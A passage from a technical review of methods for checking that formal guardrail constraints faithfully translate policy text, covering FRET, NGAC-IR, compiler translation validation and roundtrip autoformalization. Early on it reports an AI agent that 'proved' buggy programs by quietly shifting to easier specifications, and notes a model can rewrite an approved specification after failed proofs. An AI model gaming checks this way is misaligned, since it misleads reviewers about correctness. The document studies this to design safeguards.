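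Experts make this kind of mistake too. The developers of one CompCert variant had to specify a processor instruction that reads memory without stopping the program if the address is invalid. According to the processor's documentation, such a read returns 0, so they wrote that into the specification, and all the proofs succeeded. But some addresses that are invalid in CompCert are valid on the processor, which protects memory in large pages. A read just past the end of a variable may therefore return whatever is stored there. Monniaux and Boulmé report that the developers later changed the specification to make the value undefined.

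A model required to produce a proof may also shift to a specification that is easier to satisfy. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, gave an AI agent 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, each with a statement of what the program should do. The agent had to restate each problem in a formal language and prove it with a sound verifier, which accepts only valid proofs. It "proved" 98% of the programs in each group. The proofs were valid, but the formal problems no longer matched the original programs.

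Lahiri's own system did much better by splitting the work into stages. It keeps the goal of the proof out of the translation steps and prevents the agent from changing the translated program while searching for a proof. It gave a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were correct. Most of its errors came from wrong assumptions about which inputs a program had to handle. Lahiri does not claim that the formalisation is sound, because parts of the original problem exist only in informal language.

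An airline using interwhen's method could take a similar precaution by having a reviewer approve the specification first and then allowing the model to change only the function and the proof. Otherwise, the model can rewrite the specification along with the function after each failed proof, so a reviewer who approved an early draft may not have seen the version that Lean accepted.

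## Restricting what the model writes: structured language and intermediate forms

A proof about a translation can start only where the text has an exact meaning. In most of the systems described so far, the text has no exact meaning until a language model has turned ordinary English into a finished rule. Two designs introduce exact meaning earlier. In the first, people write the policy in a restricted English that a program translates by fixed rules. In the second, a model fills in a fixed form for each sentence of ordinary English, and conventional software builds the rule from the form. Both designs still include a step from ordinary English that cannot be proved correct, but that step is smaller.

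### Writing requirements in restricted English

FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) is an open-source program from NASA. Engineers use it to write requirements in FRETish, a restricted English whose sentences consist of fields in a fixed order. The airline's cancellation rule could read:

> whenever cancel the Agent shall immediately satisfy (B | F | (I & C))

Here "cancel" is true at each step where the agent makes a cancellation call, "|" means "or", and "&" means "and".

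| Field | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (optional) | The modes of operation in which the requirement applies | left out, so it always applies |
| Condition (optional) | What triggers the requirement | whenever cancel |
| Component | What has to comply | the Agent |
| Timing (optional) | When the response must hold | immediately |
| Response | What must be true | satisfy (B \| F \| (I & C)) |

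*Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper about a robot that helps people dress, also lists an optional probability field for behaviour that a system can guarantee only with a certain probability.

FRET converts each sentence into temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually". The cancellation rule becomes

always (cancel → (B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C))).

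The formula's structure depends on the scope, condition and timing. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, count eight scopes, two options for the condition and ten timings, which give 160 combinations. FRET builds the formula for each combination from smaller parts. One of their examples requires an aircraft in flight to raise a warning within three seconds of coming too close to another. The timing gives "a warning occurs within three seconds", the condition applies this to each moment when the aircraft come too close, and the scope limits it to periods of flight.

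Fixed rules also decide cases that the English leaves open. For example, if flight mode ends two seconds after the aircraft come too close and no warning has sounded, FRET counts the requirement as met.

An author can still misunderstand the language. FRET treats "if" and "when" as synonyms of "upon", which triggers a requirement only at the step where its condition changes from false to true. Suppose the airline writes "if cancel" instead of "whenever cancel", and the agent cancels two bookings in consecutive steps. The condition stays true from one step to the next, so the rule never applies to the second booking. If the author leaves out "immediately", FRET assumes "eventually". The rule then requires the facts to justify the cancellation only at some later time, which a gate that decides before each action cannot enforce.

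### How researchers checked FRET's formulas

FRETish has a formal semantics, so the kind of theorem that cannot be stated for ordinary policy text can be stated for FRETish. Conrad and colleagues proved it in PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs. For every requirement r and every finite history h of events,

h complies with r ⇔ h satisfies Φ(r),

where Φ(r) is the formula that FRET generates. The proof covers formulas that look back over past events, which suits a guardrail because it must also decide from the history so far.

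Before attempting the proof, the team ran 10,000 test cases to compare their mathematical definition of FRETish with the one already built into FRET's test software. The proof then exposed two mistakes in the published description of the translation algorithm. For one, the description omitted the case in which a mode is already active at the start. FRET's code contained neither mistake.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, later added "whenever" and the probability field, which raised the number of combinations from 160 to 560. For the larger set, they proved only that the algorithm finishes and produces a grammatically valid formula. They checked the formulas' meaning with tests on more than 7,000 randomly generated models of system behaviour. The tests revealed an error in the formula for requirements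 that apply during a particular mode, which in its first version imposed nothing if the mode never ended. The faulty and corrected formulas look so similar that, according to Mavridou and colleagues, a person could easily have missed the difference.

### What authors give up, and what it costs them

Mavridou and colleagues tried to express 391 requirements from published research, a public benchmark and an aviation project in FRETish, and succeeded with 334, about 85%. Most of the failures involved combinations of time operators that FRET lacks. For example, FRETish can express a requirement that something happen within two seconds, but not between half a second and two seconds. The success rate might be lower for ordinary company policies, because the researchers had excluded requirements that needed a different kind of logic, and many of the rest came from people who work with formal methods.

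Policies often make statements about "every" or "any" item, which FRETish cannot express directly. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, needed extra variables to stand in for such statements in 7 of the 28 requirements for an inspection robot. The airline would have the same problem with a rule that every passenger on a booking must agree to a change.

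Rewriting a requirement in FRETish also reveals how much the original didn't specify. An industrial partner gave Farrell and colleagues 14 requirements in ordinary English for an aircraft engine controller. After discussions with experts and a study of 20 test cases, the team had expanded these to 42. FRET can group the 28 new requirements under the originals, but *Plenty to FRET About* explains that this grouping has no logical effect. The grouping therefore doesn't show that the detailed requirements cover everything in the original.

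In the aviation project, Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months confirming with engineers from the aerospace group RTX that 21 formulas matched the intended meaning. The engineers called the learning period short, but said that conditions and modes require an understanding that "goes beyond the immediate natural intuition of a novice user".

### Having a model write the restricted English

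A language model can take over the rewriting. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a system in which a model writes FRETish, or a similar restricted language, and fixed rules convert the result into a formula. The researchers tested it on 218 requirements from five sources, including a lung ventilator and an autopilot. Each method had ten attempts per requirement and succeeded if at least one matched a formula that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS succeeded 1.57 times as often as the best rival method with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 1.43 times as often with GPT-4.1. One rival method had the model choose from the logical templates behind the restricted language, so ARTEMIS's advantage came from writing in something close to English and not only from having fewer options.

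For 14% of the requirements, Gemini produced no plausible formula in up to 1,000 candidates. Other requirements had too many plausible formulas, in one case 64. ARTEMIS leaves the choice to a person, who accepts or rejects short sequences of events until one meaning remains. In simulations, where the answers came from an expert's formula, this took at most 11 sequences for any requirement.

Reliable conversion from an intermediate language into logic is little evidence that the model translated the original requirement correctly. In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a fairly small model to write an intermediate language with phrases such as "always" and "in the next state", which a parser converts into temporal logic. The conversion preserved the meaning of all 15 million formulas on which they tested it. Of the system's final outputs, 86% were formulas that some behaviour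 could satisfy and some could violate, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Some of the others may be defensible readings of ambiguous requirements. Still, as with AgentCore's solver, checking that a formula can be satisfied will not usually catch a misreading.

### NGAC-IR: a form, a grammar and a compiler

NGAC-IR, the newer of two systems by Habib and colleagues, has the model fill in a form, called an intermediate representation (IR), instead of writing restricted English. The system produces policies for Next Generation Access Control (NGAC), a NIST standard that stores a policy as a graph of users, resources and the permissions that connect them.

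The model receives each sentence with the two sentences before it and six worked examples. For each sentence, it records one or more permissions, prohibitions, obligations or assignments to groups. A permission has separate entries for who may act, the action, the resource, the strength of the rule ("must", "may" or "should") and any condition. The model can also record containments, which state only that one thing belongs to another, such as a list to a system.

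The form makes some mistakes impossible. Users and resources have different types, so the model cannot write a rule that treats a medical record as a user. The model can also write "students can register" and "students cannot register after registration closes" as separate rules without creating a conflict, because the second has a condition. But the form cannot express quantities. The airline's 24-hour limit would have to appear as a named fact, such as "recent_booking = true", and other software would have to check whether it was true.

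A grammar keeps the model's output within the form. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid form and blocks the rest. The output can then be invalid only if the model reaches the length limit before finishing, which never happened in the tests.

A compiler builds the graph using fixed rules, so the same form always produces the same graph. Given "doctors may read patient records", it creates one node for doctors and another for patient records, then connects them with an edge labelled "read". It stores any condition on that edge and checks the finished graph for circular groups, conflicts and duplicates. It also stores the identifiers of the source sentences with each node, edge and obligation, so a reviewer who doubts a rule can find the text behind it.

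### Results on 714 sentences

Habib and colleagues ran NGAC-IR with the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 714 policy sentences from the documents they had used for Text2NGAC. The compiler could process every output with the grammar and 95.5% without it. Of the 32 outputs that failed, 26 had a missing part or one of the wrong kind, and 6 contained fields that the form does not have.

The grammar did not make the model noticeably more accurate. The model's output exactly matched a human annotator's rules 44.1% of the time without the grammar and 44.5% with it. The form the model wrote in made more difference, since the same model matched the annotator on only 40.9% of sentences when it wrote NGAC rules directly.

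The blind comparison of rules with their sentences, in which NGAC-IR scored 95.7%, also covered four alternatives.

| System | Faithful | No problem at all |
|---|---|---|
| NGAC-IR | 95.7% | 77.0% |
| Same model writing rules directly, told the correct type of rule | 90.3% | 71.3% |
| Text2NGAC, the group's earlier system | 90.2% | 73.0% |
| Same model writing rules directly, predicting the type of rule | 89.5% | 69.6% |
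| Code4Policy, an earlier method by another group | 83.9% | 51.7% |

"Faithful" is a loose standard here because it allows minor problems, such as an overly general name. If that name refers to a resource, the rule can grant access that the sentence does not. The last column is closer to the share of rules that match their sentences exactly. The researchers also assigned the marks themselves, in a single pass, with help from a language model.

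NGAC-IR made errors on 31 sentences:

- In 18 cases, the model recorded a permission or duty only as a containment.
- In 7 cases, an obligation had the wrong trigger.
- In 4 cases, the model dropped a condition.
- One rule named the wrong object, and one came from an empty sentence.

The most common error would usually block access that should be allowed. For example, in one sentence a health worker is presented with a list of conflicting appointments, which implies permission to see the list. A rule that only places the list inside the system gives the worker no access. Dropping a condition that limits a permission is more dangerous, because the permission then applies all the time. The grammar could not have prevented these errors, because all of the outputs fit the form. The translation system also has a check that writes rules back in English and flags suspect ones for a person to review.

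The test began with sentences that people had already identified as policy, so it did not measure whether the system would find every requirement in a document. The model is given only two earlier sentences as context, so it could miss an exception in the next paragraph. Datla and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave models single sentences.

### Conditions that disappeared at export

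A correct intermediate form can still lead to a wrong constraint. NGAC-IR exports its graph to the Policy Machine, NIST's reference software for enforcing NGAC policies. The Policy Machine cannot check conditions, so the export keeps them only as comments, and conditional permissions are granted whether or not their conditions are met. This made 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%) broader than the policy.

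Habib and colleagues recommend a strict export that leaves out conditional permissions and lists them for the application to check. It keeps conditional prohibitions but applies them unconditionally, which can only deny more requests. The airline's cancellation rule consists entirely of conditional permissions, so the agent could cancel any booking under the ordinary export and none under the strict one until somebody wrote code to check the conditions. That code would need its own assurance.

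The researchers sent 390 access requests to the Policy Machine, and it gave the expected answer to every one with either export. They derived the expected answers from the compiled graph, so the result shows that the Policy Machine enforced the graph correctly, but not that the graph matched the original sentences.

### Who does the work, and which errors remain

| | Person writes FRETish | Model writes FRETish (ARTEMIS) | Model fills in a form (NGAC-IR) |
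|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | Learning the language, rewriting each requirement and confirming its meaning | Checking how the model divided each requirement, then judging sample events | Reviewing flagged rules and handling what the export leaves out |
| Errors that can remain | The author misreads the policy or misunderstands a FRETish word | The model never proposes the right meaning, or the person misjudges an example | The model misreads a sentence and nothing flags it, or the enforcement software cannot express the rule |

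NGAC-IR translated all 714 sentences in about 20 minutes on a single server with two consumer graphics cards, while the RTX project took 30 hours to confirm 21 formulas. This comparison overstates the model's advantage, because people spent those 30 hours agreeing on what the requirements meant, and nobody did that for the 714 sentences. For a long manual that already exists, an intermediate form is probably the only practical choice. A short policy that controls payments could justify the effort of using restricted English.

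Unlike a form filled in by a model, restricted English could also serve as the official policy. If the airline adopted the FRETish version, it would have no translation from ordinary English to verify and would only need to check that it had written the policy it wanted. Most organisations would probably keep the ordinary English version as the official one, since staff and customers have to read it, and somebody would then still have to compare the two versions.

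## Translation validation in compilers: checking each output

Restricted English and fixed forms leave a language model fewer ways to make mistakes, but it can still misread a sentence, and nobody can prove that it never will. Compiler researchers had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they could not prove a realistic compiler correct. One response, called translation validation, was to check every translation the compiler made instead of trusting the compiler.

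Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the method in *Translation Validation* (1998). They argued that even a minor change to a proved compiler requires redoing the proof, which discourages improvements. A validator compares only the compiler's input and output, regardless of how the compiler works. This would suit a translator whose language model changes often.

### What the validator has to prove

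Pnueli and colleagues' compiler translates SIGNAL, a language for control systems, into C. In SIGNAL, all of a program's statements take effect together at each step, and a variable may have no value in some steps. Their example program reads a number, outputs it, counts down to 1, and then reads the next number. Given 3 and then 5, it outputs 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. The compiled C program does the same in a loop, but takes several lines to complete one SIGNAL step. Between those lines, its variables can hold a mixture of old and new values, so the researchers compare the programs at only one line of the loop, just after the C program outputs a number.

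Let S be the source program and T the compiled program. A mapping m turns each state of T into what an observer of S would see. For each observable variable, it either keeps the value or marks the variable as absent, and away from the comparison line it marks them all as absent. T correctly implements S if

m(runs of T) ⊆ runs of S.

Like CompCert's theorem, a successful validation shows that the compiled program T does only what the source program S could have done. The result applies only to that S and T, whereas CompCert's theorem covers every program the compiler accepts.

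These programs never stop, so the validator checks the condition by induction, which covers runs of any length. It needs an invariant, which is a statement that holds in every state T can reach, and an expression for each variable of S in terms of T's variables. It checks that the invariant holds at the start and that every step of T preserves it. It also checks that T starts in a state that S permits, and that each step of T corresponds to a permitted step of S, possibly one that leaves S's state unchanged.

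No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every pair of programs. Pnueli and colleagues could construct their invariants automatically because the code generator always produces a loop with the same structure. They expect that each validator will need to be tailored to its translator.

If the checks succeed, the validator writes out the proof, and a much simpler program confirms it. If they fail, the validator outputs a counterexample, a scenario where the compiled program behaves differently from the source.

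### Matching optimised code to its source

Optimising compilers change the structure of a program, which makes the output harder to compare with the source. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) describes a validator for GCC that compares the program before and after each compiler pass.

In one example, a loop counts i up from 0 and stores the value g × i + 3 each time. The optimised version avoids the multiplication. It keeps a running value r, which starts at 3 and grows by g on every pass through the loop. To show that both versions store the same values, the validator has to establish

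r = g × i + 3

at the start of every pass. The equation holds at first, when i = 0 and r = 3. If it holds at the start of one pass, then at the next i has become i + 1 and r has become

r + g = g × i + 3 + g = g × (i + 1) + 3,

so it still holds. The validator must also show that both loops end after the same number of passes. A list of matching points in the two programs, with the equations that hold at each, is called a simulation relation.

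A compiler could supply this relation, but GCC doesn't, so Necula's validator infers it. It runs each stretch of code with symbols in place of numbers, which removes superficial differences such as renamed variables or reordered instructions. It then matches the branches in the two versions using clues such as the functions they call and the source lines they came from. Finally, it solves the resulting equations.

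The proof for the loop also assumes that storing a value in the array never changes g. A write past the end of the array could change it, but GCC ignores this possibility. The validator has to ignore it too, or it would reject the optimisation. Necula's validator therefore can't catch a mistake in an assumption it shares with the compiler.

### A counterexample from Alive2

*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes a validator for LLVM, another widely used compiler. Alive2 turns a function and its optimised version into formulas. An SMT solver then searches for an input on which the optimised version does something the original could not have done. Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change a program's meaning in ways the language allows, so Alive2 doesn't require the two versions to be equivalent.

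One bug it found concerned the sum a + b + c + d of four 8-bit numbers, which range from −128 to 127. The original code adds them from left to right and declares that no addition will go outside this range. If one does, the result is "poison", LLVM's marker for a meaningless value. The optimised code computes a + c and b + d, then adds the two results, and keeps the declaration.

Suppose the solver tries a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100:

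- **Original:** 100 − 100 = 0, then 0 + 100 = 100, then 100 − 100 = 0. Every result is in range, so the function returns 0.
- **Optimised:** a + c = 200, which is out of range, so the function returns poison.

The original could never return poison for these inputs, so this is a counterexample. Tests that used only small numbers, out of about 4.3 billion possible inputs, would have missed it. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by dropping the declaration from the optimised code. Out-of-range results then wrap around: 200 becomes −56 and −200 becomes 56, so the sum is 0 again.

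Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own test suite and detected 121 violations, although 15 of these came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. They reported 47 bugs, of which 28 had been fixed by publication. LLVM's tests had seldom failed on this code because they compare the optimised code with the text a developer expects, so wrong code passes if the developer expected it.

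### Faults in the language reference

Some of the bugs came from gaps in the English reference document for LLVM's intermediate language. The document was vague about what happens when poison reaches an instruction that chooses between two values. Lopes and colleagues count at least five possible meanings, and different parts of the compiler relied on different ones, so LLVM miscompiled real programs. The developers had to agree on one meaning before they could correct the code. The work led to eight changes to the reference document.

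The researchers' own reading could also need changing. They reported that some optimisations of an instruction that rearranges lists of values were incorrect, but after discussion the developers settled on a different meaning from the one the researchers had assumed. A counterexample shows that the code and the formal semantics do not match, and people have to decide which to change.

### Checking the seL4 binary

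In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) checked the whole path from C source code to machine instructions for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which they compiled with unmodified GCC. Earlier work had proved that the kernel, about 9,500 lines of C, matched its specification.

They translated both sides into a common language of simple operations. For the source side, they started from the formal version of the C code used in the earlier proofs. For the binary side, a decompiler turned the instructions into mathematical functions and proved each one correct against a formal description of the ARM processor. For example, a function that averages two numbers becomes an addition followed by a shift of one binary place to the right. SMT solvers then compared the two versions of each function. For loops, the software searched for points where the two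 versions continue to correspond and used induction from there.

| | Optimisation level 1 | Optimisation level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Function pairs | 260 | 225 |
| Proved | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Aborted | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, 21 of the 26 aborted functions control the hardware, and the earlier proofs had also left them out. At level 2, most of the failed proofs involved loops that GCC had restructured. The kernel normally uses level 2, and switching to level 1 makes system calls 15–20% slower.

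Sewell and colleagues found no errors in the compiler, but they did find small mismatches between GCC and the formal version of C, for instance over when a program may use one memory address for two types of data. The binary check starts from the same formalization as the earlier proofs, so that formalization doesn't have to match the C standard.

The result still depends on the solvers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014), a follow-up to the seL4 work, says the team chose a representation to suit certain highly optimised solvers, and aims to repeat the result with the most dependable tools available. The concern is reasonable, because one of the two solvers used for seL4 was Z3. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that made Z3 unsound, meaning that it could give a wrong answer.

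### Evidence supplied by the translator

Validation is easier if the translator also outputs an explanation of what it did. A certifying algorithm outputs evidence along with each answer, and checking the evidence is much simpler than finding the answer. For instance, a program that reports that 8,051 is not prime can supply the factors 83 and 97. Anyone can check the result by multiplying them, without knowing how the program found them.

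Proof-carrying code, which Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, applies this idea to software from an untrusted source. The supplier attaches a proof that the code obeys a stated safety rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the code. Certifying compilers generate such proofs automatically. Necula and Lee's Touchstone compiler, for example, proves that its output respects the types of its data. This is much weaker than proving that the output behaves as the source program specifies, but the checks still exposed many bugs in Touchstone.

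The same approach works for full translations if the compiler outputs the relation between the two programs. Namjoshi and Zuck (2013) call this witness generation and contrast it with translation validation, which relies on heuristics to guess the relation. Necula also wanted compilers to record their changes so that validation wouldn't require guessing. A wrong witness does no harm because the checker rejects it.

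A language model can cite the policy sentence behind each rule, but no simple checker can confirm that the two mean the same thing.

### Proving the validator correct

An unproved validator may contain bugs of its own, and validators are hard to test. As Tristan and Leroy point out in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators* (2008), there are plenty of correct translations that a validator should accept, but it is difficult to assemble a thorough collection of wrong ones. They proved their validators correct instead. A validator V is verified if, for every source program S and compiled program T,

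V(S, T) = true ⇒ T preserves the meaning of S.

Any compiler can be combined with V to make a verified compiler, which outputs T only when V accepts it. This works even if nobody has proved anything about the original compiler, which can use heuristics or random choices, or even be a language model. V would reject a faulty translation however many times it was resubmitted, whereas an erratic judging model would eventually accept it.

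Tristan and Leroy built validators for two optimisations that reorder instructions, and proved the validators correct using the proof assistant Coq. Like Necula, they compare the symbolic results of the old and new code, but equal results do not guarantee that both behave the same way. For example, a program that divides x by zero and then sets x to 1 has the same symbolic result as one that only sets x to 1, but the first program crashes. The validators therefore also check that the new code performs no operation that could fail unless the old code performed it too.

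A verified validator removes the need to trust the compiler. Users must still trust Coq and the software that makes the validator runnable, as well as the definitions of the two languages and of "preserves the meaning".

### False alarms, bounds and timeouts

Because program equivalence is undecidable in general, researchers have to choose how their validators will fall short.

For some optimisations, Necula's validator wrongly reported an error in about 10% of functions. When Necula tried the validator on an old version of GCC with a known bug in one loop optimisation, it flagged the bug but also raised three false alarms in the same 100-line program. False alarms are safe if an alarm stops the translation, but a person has to investigate each one, and reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alarms. Validation also made compilation about four times slower.

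Alive2 avoids false alarms but in exchange misses some bugs. It checks only a limited number of iterations of each loop, so it misses errors that appear later. It detected 29 of 36 known LLVM bugs chosen at random. Of the seven it missed, one needed about 65,000 iterations to appear, and five involved a simplification in how Alive2 models memory.

Many checks also end without an answer. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 while compiling five programs, including the database SQLite, and limited each solver call to one minute. Added together, the outcomes for the function pairs that optimisation had changed were:

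| Outcome | Function pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 5,364 | 22% |
| Violation found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
| Used a feature that Alive2 doesn't support | 12,840 | 53% |

Raising the time limit from one minute to five increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. When the goal is to find bugs, a check that ends without an answer at worst misses a bug, but a validator that decides whether to install a rule would have to reject the rule.

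These problems would be smaller when comparing two Cedar policies, because the solver can always reach an answer. The greater problem is that policy text lacks most of what translation validation needs.

### What translation validation needs

The table adapts the ingredients that Pnueli and colleagues list, and marks which are missing when the source is ordinary prose.

| Requirement | In a compiler | From policy text to a constraint |
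|---|---|---|
| Formal semantics for the source | A definition of C, SIGNAL or LLVM's intermediate language | **Missing** |
| Formal semantics for the target | A definition of the compiled language or the processor | Present for Cedar or Lean; missing for prompts and trained classifiers |
| A relation that defines a correct translation | The target does only what the source allows | **Missing in usable form:** "allows only what the policy permits" has no exact meaning until somebody formalises the policy |
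| A decision procedure for that relation | A solver or a specialised algorithm, within limits | **Missing:** solvers compare formulas, not a formula with a paragraph |
| A simple checker for the evidence (optional) | A proof checker | **Missing:** no form of evidence about the meaning of prose that a simple program could confirm |

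## Checking a generated constraint against its source text

Policy text has no formal semantics, so a person or a language model has to read the English to check a generated constraint against it. A model can misread the text when checking the constraint, just as it can when translating the policy. Designers can still choose what question the model answers and give parts of the comparison to ordinary software or a solver.

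### Writing a rule back in English

Back-translation turns a generated rule into an ordinary sentence so that a reader can compare it with the source policy. If the airline's translator had produced B ∨ F ∨ I, the sentence would be "The agent may cancel a booking if the customer made it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer has travel insurance." A reader checking this against the policy has a fair chance of noticing that the condition about covered reasons is missing.

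A model that writes a sentence describing a generated rule should not have access to the source text. If it does, it may write something closer to the policy than to the rule, which would hide a translation error. Palumbo and colleagues therefore withhold the source requirement from the model that describes FORGE's rules. NGAC-IR uses ordinary software instead of a model to put the actor, action, resource and condition into a fixed sentence template.

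Habib and colleagues built a check for NGAC-IR that uses a separate model call as the judge. The judge receives the written-out rule, the source sentence and the two sentences before it. It may use those two earlier sentences only to work out what words such as "he" refer to. It decides whether the source sentence states the rule and how the resources named in the two compare: identical, broader, narrower or unrelated. It also gives a one-line reason. Because one sentence can state several rules, the written-out rule has to match only one of them.

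The judge therefore can't detect that a rule is missing. Five simple software checks partly make up for this. One flags a sentence that contains a word such as "can" or "must" when the translator recorded only a containment. Another does the same for phrases such as "is presented with", which imply permission to see something. The other three flag obligations triggered by their own response, verbs such as "has" recorded as actions, and empty source sentences.

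Anything flagged goes to a person, who sees the sentence, the judge's reason and the exported rule. If the rule is wrong, the person corrects the form for that sentence, and the compiler rebuilds the policy in seconds.

### Inserted errors and real errors

To test the judge, Habib and colleagues inserted errors into the policy graphs from their earlier system, Text2NGAC. They first replaced the resource in 120 permissions with a broader one, for example "patient record" instead of the patient's medical identifier. Text2NGAC's structural tests, which check only whether a graph is well formed, found 11 of these errors (9.2%). The judge found 109 (90.8%), and a detector written specifically for this error found 95.0%.

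They then inserted five more kinds of error.

| Inserted error | Cases | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Permission turned into a prohibition, or the reverse | 120 | 100% |
| Obligation given a different response | 50 | 100% |
| Resource replaced by an unrelated one | 120 | 98.3% |
| Actor replaced | 120 | 95.0% |
| Resource replaced by a broader one | 120 | 90.8% |
| Action replaced | 120 | 86.7% |
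| **All** | **650** | **94.6%** |

The judge also flagged 14 of 610 unaltered permissions (2.3%) and 15 of 58 unaltered obligations (26%). Many of the flagged obligations seem to contain real mistakes made by the earlier system.

The inserted errors are probably easier to spot than typical translation errors. In the five added kinds, each wrong name shares no word with the original and doesn't appear in the source sentence. None of the six kinds removes a condition.

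Habib and colleagues also ran the whole check on NGAC-IR's real output, 1,148 rules from 714 sentences. The check flagged 75 sentences (10.5%) for review, including 26 of the 31 that the researchers had marked as errors. Of the other 49, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct, so a third of the sentences sent for review had correct output. The check did not flag another 109 sentences with minor problems, such as overly general names.

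| Error in NGAC-IR's output | Errors | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Permission or duty recorded only as a containment | 18 | 17 |
| Wrong trigger for an obligation | 7 | 7 |
| Dropped condition | 4 | 1 |
| Wrong object | 1 | 0 |
| Rule from an empty sentence | 1 | 1 |

Most of the success with the most common error comes from the software checks, because a containment has no rule for the judge to examine. The check for phrases such as "is presented with" flagged 11 sentences, 10 of which were errors. Those phrases suit the requirements documents in the test, so a company whose policies use other wording would need to adapt the checks.

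Dropped conditions are harder to detect. Suppose a policy lets students register until registration closes, but the generated rule says only that students may register. The judge has to decide whether the policy sentence states this rule, and it may accept the rule because every word of it appears in the sentence. The answers available to the judge also direct attention to the resource rather than the condition. Habib and colleagues conclude that finding such errors requires a check that compares the rule's conditions and names with the sentence.

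The judge in these tests was the same model that had filled in the forms. A judge from another model family found 24 of the 31 errors, and the two judges together missed only 4.

### Formalising the text twice

A solver can take over part of the comparison if the back-translation becomes a formula again. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, describe a procedure that needs no reference formula written by a person:

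1. A model formalises the source text x as a formula y₁.
2. A separate call translates y₁ into English, giving x′, without seeing x.
3. Another call formalises x′ as y₂, without seeing x or y₁.
4. The SMT solver Z3 searches for a case in which y₁ and y₂ give different results.

Every call receives the same fixed vocabulary, which can include close to 200 predicates. If the solver finds no differing case, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes. Otherwise, a judge model receives x, y₁, x′ and y₂ and looks for the first step that changed the meaning. Its explanation may refer only to that step's input and output. A repair call uses the explanation to correct the step's output, the system reruns the later steps, and the solver compares the formulas again. If the formulas still differ after three rounds, the system stops.

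For example, suppose y₁ is the correct cancellation rule, B ∨ F ∨ (I ∧ C), and the back-translation reads "customers may cancel if they booked within 24 hours, or the airline cancelled the flight, or they have insurance, and the insurance covers the reason". The third step might apply the last condition to everyone and produce the moved bracket, (B ∨ F ∨ I) ∧ C. The solver would find a customer who booked an hour ago and whose reason isn't covered. The judge should attribute the mismatch to the second step's ambiguous sentence. The repair makes the English clearer but doesn't improve y₁, which was already correct.

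Amrollahi and colleagues tested the procedure on 227 rules, 150 from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. The table gives the number of rules for which the two formulas ended up equivalent.

| Rules and model | No repair | Redo a random step | Redo everything | Redo the diagnosed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 (150 rules) | 67 | 100 | 97 | 128 |
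| Traffic, GPT-5.2 (150) | 92 | 118 | 127 | 124 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 (77) | 48 | 60 | 63 | 66 |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 (76) | 51 | 59 | 65 | 60 |

GPT-5.2 produced no formula for one wildlife rule. Diagnosis helped Claude but not GPT-5.2, which located the fault in the first step in 83% of rounds on traffic rules and 97% on wildlife rules. Much of this pattern came from the prompt's instruction that the judge examine the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, GPT-5.2 chose the first step in 9% of the traffic cases instead of 84%. When Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations, the totals rose to 136 traffic rules and 72 wildlife rules.

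In repeat runs, Claude's lead over redoing everything disappeared for the wildlife rules but held for the traffic rules.

None of the repair methods could make the formulas agree for 26 of the rules with at least one of the models. Amrollahi and colleagues found four recurring difficulties:

- **Missing vocabulary:** no predicate fits, so the two formalisations use different substitutes.
- **Nested conditions:** the two formalisations group "and" and "or" differently.
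- **Exceptions:** the back-translation restates an exception as a positive rule, and the next step then encodes the opposite meaning.
- **Dependent thresholds:** a numerical limit depends on another variable, and the translation drops the connection.

The airline's rule, short as it is, has a nested condition in I ∧ C and an exception for partly flown trips.

### What agreement between the formulas shows

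The totals in the table do not measure accuracy, because some repairs removed alarms without changing the formula that a guardrail would enforce. Only a repair to the first step changes that formula, y₁. Claude identified that step as faulty in 25% of rounds on traffic rules and 32% on wildlife rules. The other repairs changed only the back-translation or the second formula.

To test whether agreement indicates faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. They counted a rule as drifted if this model classed the source text and the back-translation as unrelated or contradictory. Across all repair methods, 28.7% of the rules that failed the solver's comparison had drifted, but so had 16.2% of the rules that passed. The second figure suggests that a pass is weak evidence on its own, though it is not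 a count of wrong translations, because wording easily misleads the small model.

One of the researchers also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the solver's check. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor fault. Of the 11 that failed, 8 were faithful and 3 had minor faults, so most of the failures in this sample were false alarms. The sample contained no seriously wrong formulas, so it can't show whether the check would catch one.

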